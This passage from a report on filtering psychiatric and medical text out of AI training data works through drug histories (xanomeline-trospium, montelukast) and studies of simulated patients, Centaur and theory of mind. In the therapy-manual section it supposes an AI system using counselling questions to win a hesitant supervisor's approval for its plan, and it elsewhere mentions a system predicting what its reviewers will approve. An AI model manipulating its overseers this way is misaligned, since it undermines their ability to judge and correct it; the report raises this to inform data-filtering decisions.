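The forced swim test for antidepressants has a similar weakness. An experimenter puts a mouse in a cylinder of water it cannot escape and times how long it floats without struggling. Many antidepressants make mice struggle for longer. Some researchers have interpreted the floating as despair, but it could also be a sensible way to save energy. The drugs can change a mouse's swimming within a day, although they usually take weeks to relieve depression in people.

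A developer who removed behavioural neuroscience would therefore lose hints about which compounds to try, but not the main evidence about whether they help patients. Even early trials in people can mislead. Iclepertin, which acts on a different messenger system, improved thinking in people with schizophrenia in a mid-stage trial, then failed in three larger ones. Anyone who wants to know which hints were right needs the later trial results.

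### Trospium and the schizophrenia trials

A small pilot study in 2008 found that xanomeline relieved several kinds of symptoms in people with schizophrenia, according to *Novel opportunities for treating complex neuropsychiatric and neurocognitive conditions*. But the drug also upset their stomachs, and development stopped.

Xanomeline's side effects came from muscarinic receptors outside the brain. *Evidence of trospium’s ability to mitigate cholinergic adverse events related to xanomeline* lists nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, sweating and excess saliva as the effects of stimulating them. Trospium blocks all the muscarinic receptors it reaches, but its permanent electric charge keeps it out of the brain. A patient who takes both drugs gets xanomeline's effect in the brain and much less of it in the gut. According to *Xanomeline-trospium*, interest in xanomeline revived after 2012, when researchers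 found that this combination could make it tolerable.

*Efficacy of xanomeline and trospium chloride in schizophrenia* (Kaul, Sawchak and colleagues, 2024) pools three five-week trials called EMERGENT. The participants were in hospital with a sudden worsening of schizophrenia, which doctors had diagnosed using the DSM criteria and a structured interview. The main measure was the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms, such as delusions and emotional withdrawal, from 1 to 7, giving a total between 30 and 210.

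Patients started with an average of about 97 points. After five weeks, the score had fallen by 19.4 points on the drug and 9.6 on placebo, and the estimated benefit was 9.9 points. In the individual trials, it was 11.6, 9.6 and 8.4 points.

Kaul and colleagues also counted the patients who improved by at least 30 percent. They first subtracted 30, the lowest possible score, from each total, so for someone who starts at 97, a 30 percent improvement is about 20 points (30 percent of 67). On the drug, 41 percent of patients improved that much, compared with 21 percent on placebo. These are good results for a new kind of antipsychotic, though the trials were short and several investigators worked for Bristol Myers Squibb, which owns the drug.

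The FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in September 2024, under the name Cobenfy. Later results were less impressive. *Cobenfy as Add-On Treatment for Schizophrenia Fails to Meet Primary Endpoint* (Kuntz, 2025) reports on the ARISE trial, in which patients took Cobenfy or a placebo alongside another antipsychotic. The two groups differed by only 2.0 PANSS points, which could easily be chance.

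Bristol Myers Squibb has also gone back to Alzheimer's disease. *Delay on Cobenfy Alzheimer Disease Psychosis Data* (Kuntz, 2025) reports that the company had to enrol more patients in one trial, ADEPT-2, after finding irregularities at some hospitals. In November 2026, the company announced the first results from another trial, ADEPT-1. Over 12 weeks, patients' average score for hallucinations and delusions fell by 12.0 points from a starting average of 14.4.

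Everyone in that part of the trial knew they were taking the drug, and there was no placebo group. BioSpace's *Acadia slides on Phase 2 miss in Alzheimer’s psychosis* describes a recent trial of a rival drug in which scores for the same symptoms fell by 12.6 points on the drug and 10.4 on placebo. If the two scales are comparable, most of the 12-point fall could have happened without Cobenfy. Placebo-controlled results should arrive in 2027, according to BioSpace's *BMS’ Cobenfy eases Alzheimer’s psychosis as expected but safety events raise questions* (2026).

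The table shows what the rule by subject would do to this history.

| Step | Under the rule by subject | What a system could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists derive xanomeline from arecoline | Stays | Nothing is missing |
| The 1997 Alzheimer's trial | Stays as neurology | Nothing, unless a filter removes the behavioural scores |
| Tests on animals given amphetamine or ketamine | Go | That the effect probably extends beyond dementia |
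| The 2008 pilot study | Goes | That people with schizophrenia improved |
| The addition of trospium | Stays | Why xanomeline was worth rescuing for schizophrenia |
| The three EMERGENT trials | Go | How large the benefit is |
| The ARISE trial | Goes | That Cobenfy added little to other antipsychotics |
| Trials in Alzheimer's psychosis | Stay | How the benefit compares with that in schizophrenia |

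The data left by this rule would still show how to make xanomeline tolerable and that it reduced hallucinations in Alzheimer's disease. A system trained on that data might even propose the combination for Alzheimer's patients, but it would have hardly any information about schizophrenia, the disease in which the evidence for the drug is strongest. The rule by cause has much the same effect, because Alzheimer's disease has an accepted biomarker and schizophrenia does not. The rule by kind of text keeps the evidence for every step, because that evidence consists of mechanisms, criteria and scores.

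### Reports about an asthma pill

Montelukast, an asthma drug first sold as Singulair, blocks leukotrienes, which narrow the airways. The FDA approved it in 1998. Many families prefer it to other asthma medicines because a pill is easier for a child to take than an inhaler is to use. In 2018, about 9.3 million Americans filled a prescription for it, including 2.3 million children under 17.

The original trials of montelukast may have missed psychiatric side effects. In the Scientific American article *Asthma Drug Still Being Prescribed to Kids Despite Potential Mental Health Risks*, the psychiatrist Seena Fazel said that such symptoms tend to develop slowly and vary from day to day. The manufacturer also thought that very little of the drug reached the brain, so investigators concentrated on physical side effects.

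Patients and parents were the first to notice montelukast's psychiatric side effects. One parent described a three-year-old who banged his head against the wall and hid butter knives under his pillow. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists* lists 1,688 reports of nightmares, 1,758 of aggression and 1,901 of suicidal thoughts in the World Health Organization's database. These counts cannot show how common the side effects are, because an unknown number of cases go unreported and publicity encourages people to report.

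In a safety notice, the FDA (2020) described 82 reports of suicide associated with montelukast between 1998 and May 2019, most of them from relatives or social media. Forty-eight reports lacked basic information, such as how long the person had taken the drug or whether they had a history of mental illness. Many of the other 34 people had additional risk factors.

The agency also compared patients on montelukast with patients on inhaled steroids in insurance claims from its Sentinel monitoring system. Across 457,377 matched pairs, it found no significant increase in self-harm or in hospital treatment for depression. Outpatient treatment for depression was 9 percent less common on montelukast. But the claims omitted symptoms that never led to a bill, and a parent who saw a child becoming aggressive might simply have stopped the pills.

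In March 2020, the FDA nevertheless required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. It reasoned that many doctors and patients did not know of the possible danger, and that hay fever, which the drug also treats, had plenty of safe alternative treatments.

### Conflicting studies

Researchers have not settled whether montelukast causes psychiatric illness. Paljarvi, Forton and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Diagnoses After Montelukast Initiation*, followed 72,490 people with asthma for a year. New psychiatric or sleep diagnoses occurred in 81 of every 1,000 people on montelukast and 73 of every 1,000 on other treatments. Anxiety and insomnia were more common with montelukast, but rates of depression and self-harm did not differ significantly. *Montelukast and Neuropsychiatric Events in Children with Asthma* (2019) reports a stronger association. Children who had needed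 hospital care for a neuropsychiatric problem had nearly twice the odds of having been prescribed the drug.

By contrast, HCPLive's *No Risk of Neuropsychiatric AEs With Montelukast Over LABA Agents* describes a study of 74,291 Swedish children in which those on montelukast had almost the same rate of psychiatric problems as those on another kind of asthma medicine. But the estimate was compatible with anything from a 16 percent reduction to a 16 percent increase, so it does not rule out the small effect that Paljarvi and colleagues found.

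Randomised trials avoid the problem that people who are prescribed montelukast may differ from those who are not. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between montelukast use and neuropsychiatric events* combines 18 such trials and finds no significant increase in these events over placebo. But the most common event counted was headache, so a rise in something much rarer, such as suicidal thoughts, would hardly affect the total.

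The most recent evidence comes from a study of 97,176 children in the United States and Quebec, summarised in Live Well News' *Montelukast linked to 40% higher ADHD risk, versus inhaled steroids* (2026). Children who started on montelukast were about 40 percent more likely to be diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) than those on inhaled steroids, with a similar increase for conduct disorders. Rates of mood and anxiety diagnoses did not differ. Earlier studies had found no link with ADHD, so other researchers need to repeat this one before doctors rely on it.

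### Hallucinations that appear only in the notes

Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, measured how much the apparent link between montelukast and neuropsychiatric events depends on which records researchers use. They studied 109,076 people with asthma who started on either montelukast or inhaled steroids, and analysed the data three times. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference.

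| Records used | Patients with any psychiatric or sleep event | Hazard ratio for montelukast |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 46.5% | 1.08 |
| Claims and coded hospital records | 50.7% | 1.04 |
| Claims, coded records and clinical notes | 67.4% | 1.01 |

The apparent risk nearly disappeared as the records improved. The notes showed symptoms after treatment, but they also showed which patients had slept badly or felt anxious beforehand, so the researchers could match the two groups more closely. All 2,304 cases of hallucinations came from the notes, as did 2,103 cases of confusion and 921 of irritability.

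This is reassuring about the average patient, but it is weaker evidence about rare reactions. Suppose 6,700 of 10,000 children would have had some psychiatric or sleep problem anyway, and montelukast gives 50 of the others terrible nightmares. The total rises to 6,750, an increase of less than 1 percent, which would barely show in the combined result. A researcher has to count nightmares separately to find those 50 children.

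Notes on the matched groups recorded hallucinations in more patients on montelukast (1,241) than on steroids (1,063), but confusion in fewer (960 versus 1,143). These raw numbers are weak evidence either way, partly because slightly more of the montelukast patients had a record of hallucinations before they started the drug. But a single category for all psychiatric events hides both differences.

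### Whether lung medicine needs psychiatric words

The FDA's montelukast warning lists 17 kinds of symptom. Someone could observe four or five of them, such as tremor, stuttering and sleepwalking, without asking what the patient feels or thinks. Most of the others, including depression, anxiety, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, need psychiatric vocabulary. A system trained without it could list sore throat and stomach pain as side effects, but would have no information on the ones that concern regulators most. It also could not recognise a false alarm, because Jaffe and colleagues needed the same vocabulary to show that the average risk was small.

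Chemistry can supply part of the answer. In November 2024, CTV News carried a Reuters report on unpublished work by FDA scientists, who found that montelukast binds to several receptors in the brain and confirmed that it enters the brains of rats. The drug behaved similarly to others with psychiatric effects, such as the antipsychotic risperidone. The results were preliminary, and the FDA did not plan to change the drug's label because of them.

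*Computational Investigation of Montelukast and Its Structural Derivatives for Binding Affinity* describes a simulation of how the drug might attach to a dopamine receptor and a serotonin receptor. A system trained only on chemistry could run such a simulation, but these receptors were chosen because antipsychotics act on the first and some drugs for anxiety and depression act on the second. Neurology would provide a little of this knowledge, since dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause hallucinations.

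The rule by subject is ambiguous here. A developer who removed whole documents might keep the montelukast studies as lung medicine, but a token filter that removed psychiatric words would leave them without results. The rule by cause is circular. It would keep the evidence only if montelukast does cause depression in some children, because their depression would then have a known bodily cause. The developer would have to know whether the drug causes depression before deciding whether to let a system study the question.

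The rule that filters by kind of text keeps the hazard ratios, the counts and the warning, but removes the parents' stories. That is enough for a system that advises on existing drugs, but it may not be enough to discover the next case like montelukast, because patients' and parents' accounts were the first evidence of a problem. Stories also help to show when evidence is poor. Reading the 82 suicide reports shows that more than half lack the facts needed to judge them, so the count alone can look more alarming than it should.

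### How many patients this affects

Schizophrenia affects about 24 million people, or 0.32 percent of the world's population, according to Mansour and colleagues. They estimate that it costs American society nearly $343 billion a year, mostly through lost work, early deaths and unpaid care by relatives. About 30 percent of patients do not respond adequately to at least two antipsychotics. For these patients, the only option with good evidence is clozapine, which has dangerous side effects.

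Many more people have psychiatric symptoms as part of another disease. BioSpace's *BMS positions Cobenfy as safer alternative ahead of pivotal Alzheimer’s psychosis readout* quotes a company executive's estimate that about 7 million Americans have an Alzheimer's diagnosis and 30 to 50 percent of them have psychosis. That would be 2.1 to 3.5 million people with a psychosis that no drug is approved to treat. The executive was talking to investors and had a reason to choose a high figure, but even the lower end is a large number. Most of the 9.3 million Americans who took montelukast in 2018 had no psychiatric illness, but their doctors still had to consider the warning.

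These groups overlap and differ too much to be added together, and any one drug has achieved less than the number of patients suggests. Cobenfy earned $56 million in the first quarter of 2026, about half a percent of its maker's revenue, partly because side effects have discouraged patients and doctors. So far, the discovery has mattered more for research than for patients, because it showed that an antipsychotic could work without acting directly on dopamine receptors.

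### Dividing the work

A developer could reply that most drug research needs no knowledge of psychiatry. Mansour and colleagues explain that xanomeline binds to the M4 receptor at two sites, which may be why its effect outlasts its presence in the blood. They report that a fatty meal cuts the body's exposure to trospium by 85 percent, so patients must take the capsules on an empty stomach. People with a certain genetic variation break xanomeline down so quickly that they get 43 percent less of it. In two-year studies, rats developed no extra tumours, although high doses affected their bile ducts. A system with no knowledge of the mind could learn all this and help design a better molecule.

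Human experts, or a second AI system, could supply the psychiatric results. The study by Jaffe and colleagues worked somewhat like this. A small language model marked mentions of symptoms in the notes, specialists checked its work on 600 notes, and the statisticians then used a table of who had which symptom. A drug research system could receive the same table without reading what a patient said. If psychiatrists judged the outcomes separately, they would also preserve some of the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want.

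The history of xanomeline supports this reply better than one might expect. By 2008, psychiatrists had good reason to think the drug could treat psychosis, but they had no way to stop it from making people sick. The solution came from pharmacology. A system with no information about schizophrenia might have suggested trospium if a psychiatrist had asked how to confine xanomeline's effects to the brain. The psychiatric and pharmacological knowledge did not have to be in the same system, although combining them might have saved some years.

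Dividing the work has drawbacks too. The second system would need a human model of its own, so the developer would have to control it as carefully as any other. A program that only recognises phrases such as "seeing things" is less worrying in this respect than a general-purpose chatbot, but it will miss symptoms that a nurse describes in an unusual way. Jaffe and colleagues instructed theirs to ignore symptoms recorded as merely possible, which reduced false alarms but caused it to miss some real cases.

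Experts who supply outcomes to a drug research system would also need to decide in advance to include symptoms in the table that nobody expects the drug to change. The investigators in the 1997 trial mainly hoped xanomeline would improve memory, but they also used a scale for hallucinations and outbursts. If they had reported only the memory scores and side effects, the chemists would have had no reason to keep working on the drug.

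## Case reports and therapy manuals: what they teach a model about minds

Drug research can mostly do without case reports and therapy manuals, because the results it depends on are in scores and tables. Removing these texts is worthwhile only if they help a model predict or influence people. Several recent experiments are relevant, but none of them involved removing such texts from a medical corpus.

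### Three texts about a man who drinks

Suppose a bus driver drinks too much. A reader can use the eleven criteria for alcohol use disorder to guess his other problems, but not what he would tell his employer.

A psychiatric case report might add that the patient drinks only before his days off, tells the company doctor he has two beers a week, and keeps vodka in the garage. He stopped for six weeks when his daughter got engaged, and started again after she asked him not to give a speech at the wedding. A reader could predict that he will lie to the doctor again, and that his daughter's opinion will affect him more than a warning about his liver. But most of these details are specific to him, and a reader would need many such reports to learn anything general about how people hide things.

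The third text is a page from a manual of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are ambivalent about changing. The counsellor asks the driver to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is to him to drink less. If he says 4, the counsellor asks why he chose 4 and not 0. To answer, he has to give his own reasons for drinking less, whereas "Why not 8?" would prompt him to defend his drinking. The counsellor then rephrases his reasons, asks for more, and sums them up before asking what he wants to do.

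A reader could use this page of the manual on almost anyone, even though it describes almost nobody. For example, if a supervisor hesitated to approve an AI system's plan, the system could ask why her confidence in it was a 4 and not a 0. Counsellors use these questions for the patient's benefit and should respect a decision not to change, but someone else could ask the same questions without doing either. Judging by content alone, a developer should worry more about a page of the manual than a page of the case report. However, counsellors need practice as well as a manual, and a model might also learn little from the instructions alone.

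### Simulated patients with every symptom

Some training programmes use language models to play psychiatric patients so that new counsellors can practise on them. *The Average Patient* (2026), by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, tested how closely such patients resemble real ones. They gave 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a one-line description naming an illness and its severity. Each model filled in questionnaires 50 times for each version of the instructions. The researchers compared the answers with those of real people with the same total score, drawn from groups such as the 41,714 adults who answered the PHQ-9's nine questions about depression in a US health survey.

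The models almost always described an average patient. For a PHQ-9 total of 16, a real person might score 3 on five symptoms, 1 on another and 0 on the remaining three. A model would be more likely to score 0 on suicidal thoughts and 2 on every other symptom. Among forms with totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5 percent of questions, compared with 10 to 15 percent for real people. The forms of two real people with the same total also differed from each other three to nine times as much as two forms from the same model.

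The simulated patients also exaggerated. When the description specified mild depression, the median total was 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

Models playing an injured student answered "not at all" on a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms at most 37 percent as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. To check whether anyone imitating a patient does this, the researchers used data from a study in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured in order to pay less tuition. These students answered "not at all" about 90 percent as often as injured students with the same totals. They came much closer to real patients than any of the models did, though this is only one small study.

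The models' answers look like what one could derive from the diagnostic criteria by reasoning that depression has nine symptoms, so a depressed person has nearly all of them. But these models had presumably already trained on a great many patients' stories and still gave the average, so their answers don't show that case reports would teach a model more about individuals than criteria do. Larger models, reasoning before answering, and more detailed descriptions helped only somewhat. None of 52 combinations of model and settings produced more than 57 percent of the variation among real people.

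A model does better when it has information about a particular person. The researchers gave some models a survey respondent's actual answers and interviewed the models in that role. The interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variation in the real answers. This case is more relevant to concerns about deception, because an AI system that works with the same supervisor every day has a lot of information about her.

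### A small model trained on therapy manuals

Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026), in *coTherapist*, came closer to testing what a model learns from texts on technique. To build an assistant for therapists, they started with a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. Their corpus of about 800 million tokens consisted of 311 books and manuals on therapy and psychiatry, notes and transcripts from several hundred lectures, and 121 clinical guidelines.

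The researchers first trained the model on these texts alone, then tuned it on the therapists' side of counselling conversations and on about 24,000 artificial examples of instructions and answers. They also let it look up passages in the books before answering. In the final version, coTherapist, the model writes a plan for its answer, then a draft, then a critique of the draft.

| Version | Overlap with a psychologist's wording (BLEU) | Similarity by another measure (InfoLM) | Resemblance to a therapist (0 to 4) |
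|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 15.8 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| After training on the texts | 17.2 | 0.42 | not rated |
| After tuning, with access to the books | 19.8 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| coTherapist | 21.0 | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Human | not measured | not measured | 3.5 |

Training on the texts accounts for 1.4 of the 5.2 points gained on BLEU and almost none of the gain on InfoLM. The larger improvements came from later steps. This suggests that manuals alone do little to make a model act like a therapist. However, the original Llama model had already been trained on a lot of web text, which probably included much popular psychology. A medical model that had not been trained on such material might gain more from the manuals.

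Another language model scored the resemblance to a therapist, so those scores deserve some caution. Twenty people, five licensed psychologists and fifteen students, also compared the last two versions without knowing which was which. They gave coTherapist 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy and the earlier version 2.1, but did not rate the original model. Adhikary and colleagues did not test whether coTherapist could change anyone's mind.

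coTherapist looks up passages when it answers, so a developer could leave every manual out of the training data and still let the finished model consult them. EleutherAI found much the same with hazardous biology, where filtering did little once the missing information was in the prompt. A developer who wanted to keep technique texts from a model would have to keep them out of the system's library as well.

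### Predicting choices without any stories

Case narratives may not be necessary for predicting people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on records of psychology experiments. The records cover 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. A typical record describes a tree with a certain number of leaves, the key the participant pressed, and how many points that earned. The records contain no patients or life stories, and hardly anything about what anyone felt.

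Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. They measured the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model has given a higher probability to what the person actually did:

NLL = −log p(actual choice)

The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama model and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur also beat Llama on kinds of experiment Centaur had not been trained on, including one on logical reasoning.

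The improvement didn't require much text. The records come to about 254 million tokens, or 0.3 percent of the medical corpus HC4. Large models may not be necessary either. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports results on a newer set of experiments. In one, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an NLL of 0.26, while Centaur, more than a hundred times its size, had 0.46. Centaur did slightly better in a similar experiment.

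The rule by kind of text, as it stands, would not remove these records, because they are neither case narratives nor technique texts. In practice this is a small problem for a biomedical corpus, because journal articles usually report averages and keep the individual choices in separate data files, which a developer could leave out.

### Whether Centaur understands anyone

Cognitive scientists have criticised Centaur heavily, and one group argues that it takes shortcuts. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always choose the letter J, whatever else the text contained. A model that followed instructions should have predicted J and failed to match the human choices. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It did worse than with the original instructions,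 so it was using them to some extent. Liu and Ding suspect that it relies partly on patterns in the answers, such as how often people repeat their last choice.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model can score well by predicting that people will repeat their last choice. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, when the better machine stops paying. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated person who followed it would never switch.

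When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a game of this kind by itself, it was slow to adapt after the machines swapped, and in some runs it never did. It also failed to reproduce how people move from exploring their options to using the best one, on a task it had been trained on. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people on that task (an average of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people). Both results can be right, since two players can earn similar totals while making different choices.

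Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that successful prediction is not an explanation. Pirolli (2025) goes further in *Not Even Wrong*, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

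The complaint about explanation matters a lot to psychology, but it should not reassure Kumar and Garrabrant, because a system can predict what its reviewers will approve without a theory of why they approve it. The evidence of shortcuts is more reassuring, because a model that mostly continues a person's past pattern would be poor at predicting how she will react to an argument she has never heard.

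### Where the ability to follow false beliefs comes from

Choosing between slot machines is also very different from using theory of mind, which researchers often test with stories about false beliefs. For example, a character puts a book in one place and leaves the room, somebody else moves it, and the model has to work out where the character thinks it is. Neurologists use similar stories to test patients with frontotemporal dementia.

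Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 versions of such stories to 17 models. They looked most closely at OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published the training data and many intermediate versions, so they could check that the test stories were not in the data and follow the ability as it developed.

OLMo 2 had learned most of the grammar in a standard test after 0.05 percent of its training text, but it needed about 12.5 percent before it did better than chance on false-belief tests. The timing doesn't show which texts gave it the ability to pass them.

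The largest OLMo 2 model's accuracy on stories about characters' beliefs depended partly on whether the question used the word "thinks". By the end of the main training stage, the model was right about 98 percent of the time when the question used that word and the character had a false belief about where a book was. When the character had watched the book being moved and so knew where it was, the model was right only 35 percent of the time with "thinks" in the question and 75 percent of the time without it.

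Writers tend to use "thinks" when someone is mistaken, and the model seems to have learned that habit along with, or in place of, an understanding of what the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found support for this in a smaller OLMo 2 model. When they added the pattern associated with "thinks" to its internal activity, the model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that finding out which documents are responsible for a model's theory of mind would require training models on carefully chosen corpora that leave out stories in the standard false-belief format. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) also proposes testing which kinds of training text improve theory of mind. Neither paper deals with biomedical text, and no published study appears to have traced a model's theory of mind to case reports, therapy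 manuals or any other medical writing.

Researchers could settle this by extending the comparison of models trained with and without psychiatric text. They would add a model trained without case narratives from any specialty, and a matching control.

### Labels for 133 million paragraphs

That experiment needs a way to find the case narratives, and Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025) built most of one in *Biomed-Enriched*. They divided about 4.5 million open-access articles from PubMed Central into 133 million paragraphs. A large language model labelled 400,000 of these as a clinical case, a study, a review or something else. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels and used it to label the rest.

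Because the labels apply to paragraphs, a developer could delete a description of one patient's paranoia from a paper on an epilepsy drug trial and keep the rest.

The small model found about 2 million paragraphs of clinical cases, or 1.5 percent of the total. Its F1 score for the four types together was 0.854. Touchent and colleagues do not give a separate score for clinical cases, which matters because cases are rare. If the model wrongly labelled 1 percent of the other 131 million paragraphs as cases, a filter would delete 1.3 million paragraphs by mistake. The score also measures only agreement with another model's labels, as with Rathi and Radford's classifier.

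Touchent and colleagues, who wanted more clinical cases in training, trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the plain collection and another on a version that repeated every article containing a clinical case ten times. The repetition raised the score on one set of professional medical questions from 59.9 to 62.9 percent, but lowered it on another, MedQA, from 44.9 to 42.1 percent. The experiment didn't test the effect of removing cases, and the repeated articles contained other paragraphs too. Still, if case reports were essential to medical knowledge, one would expect a clearer benefit from repeating them.

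Filtering by the label would remove too much in one respect, because the label covers every kind of patient. Most reports of snakebites and broken hips contain little about anyone's mind, and doctors may need them. A second classifier could pick out the reports that contain more about people's minds. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to rate features of stories, including how central a character's thoughts and emotions are to a passage, and applied it to about 13 million passages from the web.

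Broad format labels, such as "personal blog" or "review", revealed little about the features of stories, which varied within a format 89 percent as much as in the whole collection. A label such as "clinical case" may be just as coarse. The study's classifier would need retraining for medicine, where writers describe dramatic beliefs in flat language. For example, "The patient reported surveillance by relatives" contains a delusion but doesn't read like a story.

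Other material would get through because it has the wrong label. An interview study about delirium counts as a study, even when half a paragraph is a patient's own account of being kidnapped, and a review may retell a famous case. Touchent and colleagues have no category for technique texts, so instructions for a counsellor could be labelled a study, a review or "other". A developer would have to add a label for technique texts and have people check it.

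### The legal line around psychotherapy notes

Therapists have already made a similar division by hand in hospital records. The US federal privacy rule for health information (45 CFR 164.501) defines psychotherapy notes as those in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what someone said in a counselling session, and which the professional keeps separate from the rest of the medical record. Nobody may use or disclose these notes without the patient's written authorisation, with some exceptions, such as the therapist's own use of them for treatment.

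The definition leaves out prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis and progress. This information stays in the ordinary record.

Suppose the bus driver sees a psychologist. The ordinary record might state that he has moderate alcohol use disorder, takes naltrexone, attends weekly and has gone nine days without a drink. The separate notes might describe his shame about the wedding and his suspicion that his wife has searched the garage. Another doctor can usually treat him from the ordinary record alone, and an insurer can pay the bill from it. This is encouraging for the rule by kind of text because it suggests much of psychiatry remains usable without the patient's words.

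The legal definition of a psychotherapy note leaves out some private material. If the psychologist types the remark about the garage into the main record, it is no longer a psychotherapy note. Summaries of symptoms are also excluded, though they can describe a patient's belief in detail. The definition covers only mental health professionals, so it excludes a diabetes nurse's note about why a frightened patient stopped taking insulin. It doesn't apply to manuals either, but they describe no patient and so raise no privacy question.

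A developer could adopt the distinction by filtering notes by their content rather than by where they are stored. The filter would delete accounts of what patients said and keep diagnoses, drugs, test results and brief summaries, whoever wrote them.

### What ordinary medical papers still contain

Even a perfect filter for case narratives and technique texts would leave a lot of material about minds in the rest of medicine, much of it in questionnaires. Trials in cancer, heart disease and joint surgery often measure quality of life, and one of the most common questionnaires, the EQ-5D, includes questions about anxiety and depression along with walking, washing, daily activities and pain. General health surveys also include questions about mental health. The respondents in *The Average Patient* who answered questions about depression had taken part in a national survey of health and nutrition.

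Placebo effects are more informative about people than such scores. Patients who take a dummy pill often report feeling better, so researchers hide who is getting the drug. Some of the improvement on placebo in the xanomeline trials was probably ordinary recovery, but a model that read thousands of trials would learn that expectations affect what people report, and in which illnesses the effect is strongest. Without knowing this, it would misread almost every painkiller trial.

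Research on consent procedures comes closest to teaching a model techniques for influencing decisions. Investigators must explain a trial's risks and check that patients have understood them, so medical journals publish research on which explanations people misunderstand. Some of this research shows how wording changes a decision. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and her colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on hypothetical choices between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. More people chose surgery when the figures gave the chance of surviving than when they gave the equivalent chance of dying.

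The rule that filters texts by kind would keep that paper, since it reports percentages and contains no patient's story or therapist's instructions. Yet a reader can learn from it how to make a risky plan sound better. A developer could also remove research on persuasive wording, but doctors use the same findings to explain risks fairly, and a system trained without that research would give them worse advice on consent forms.
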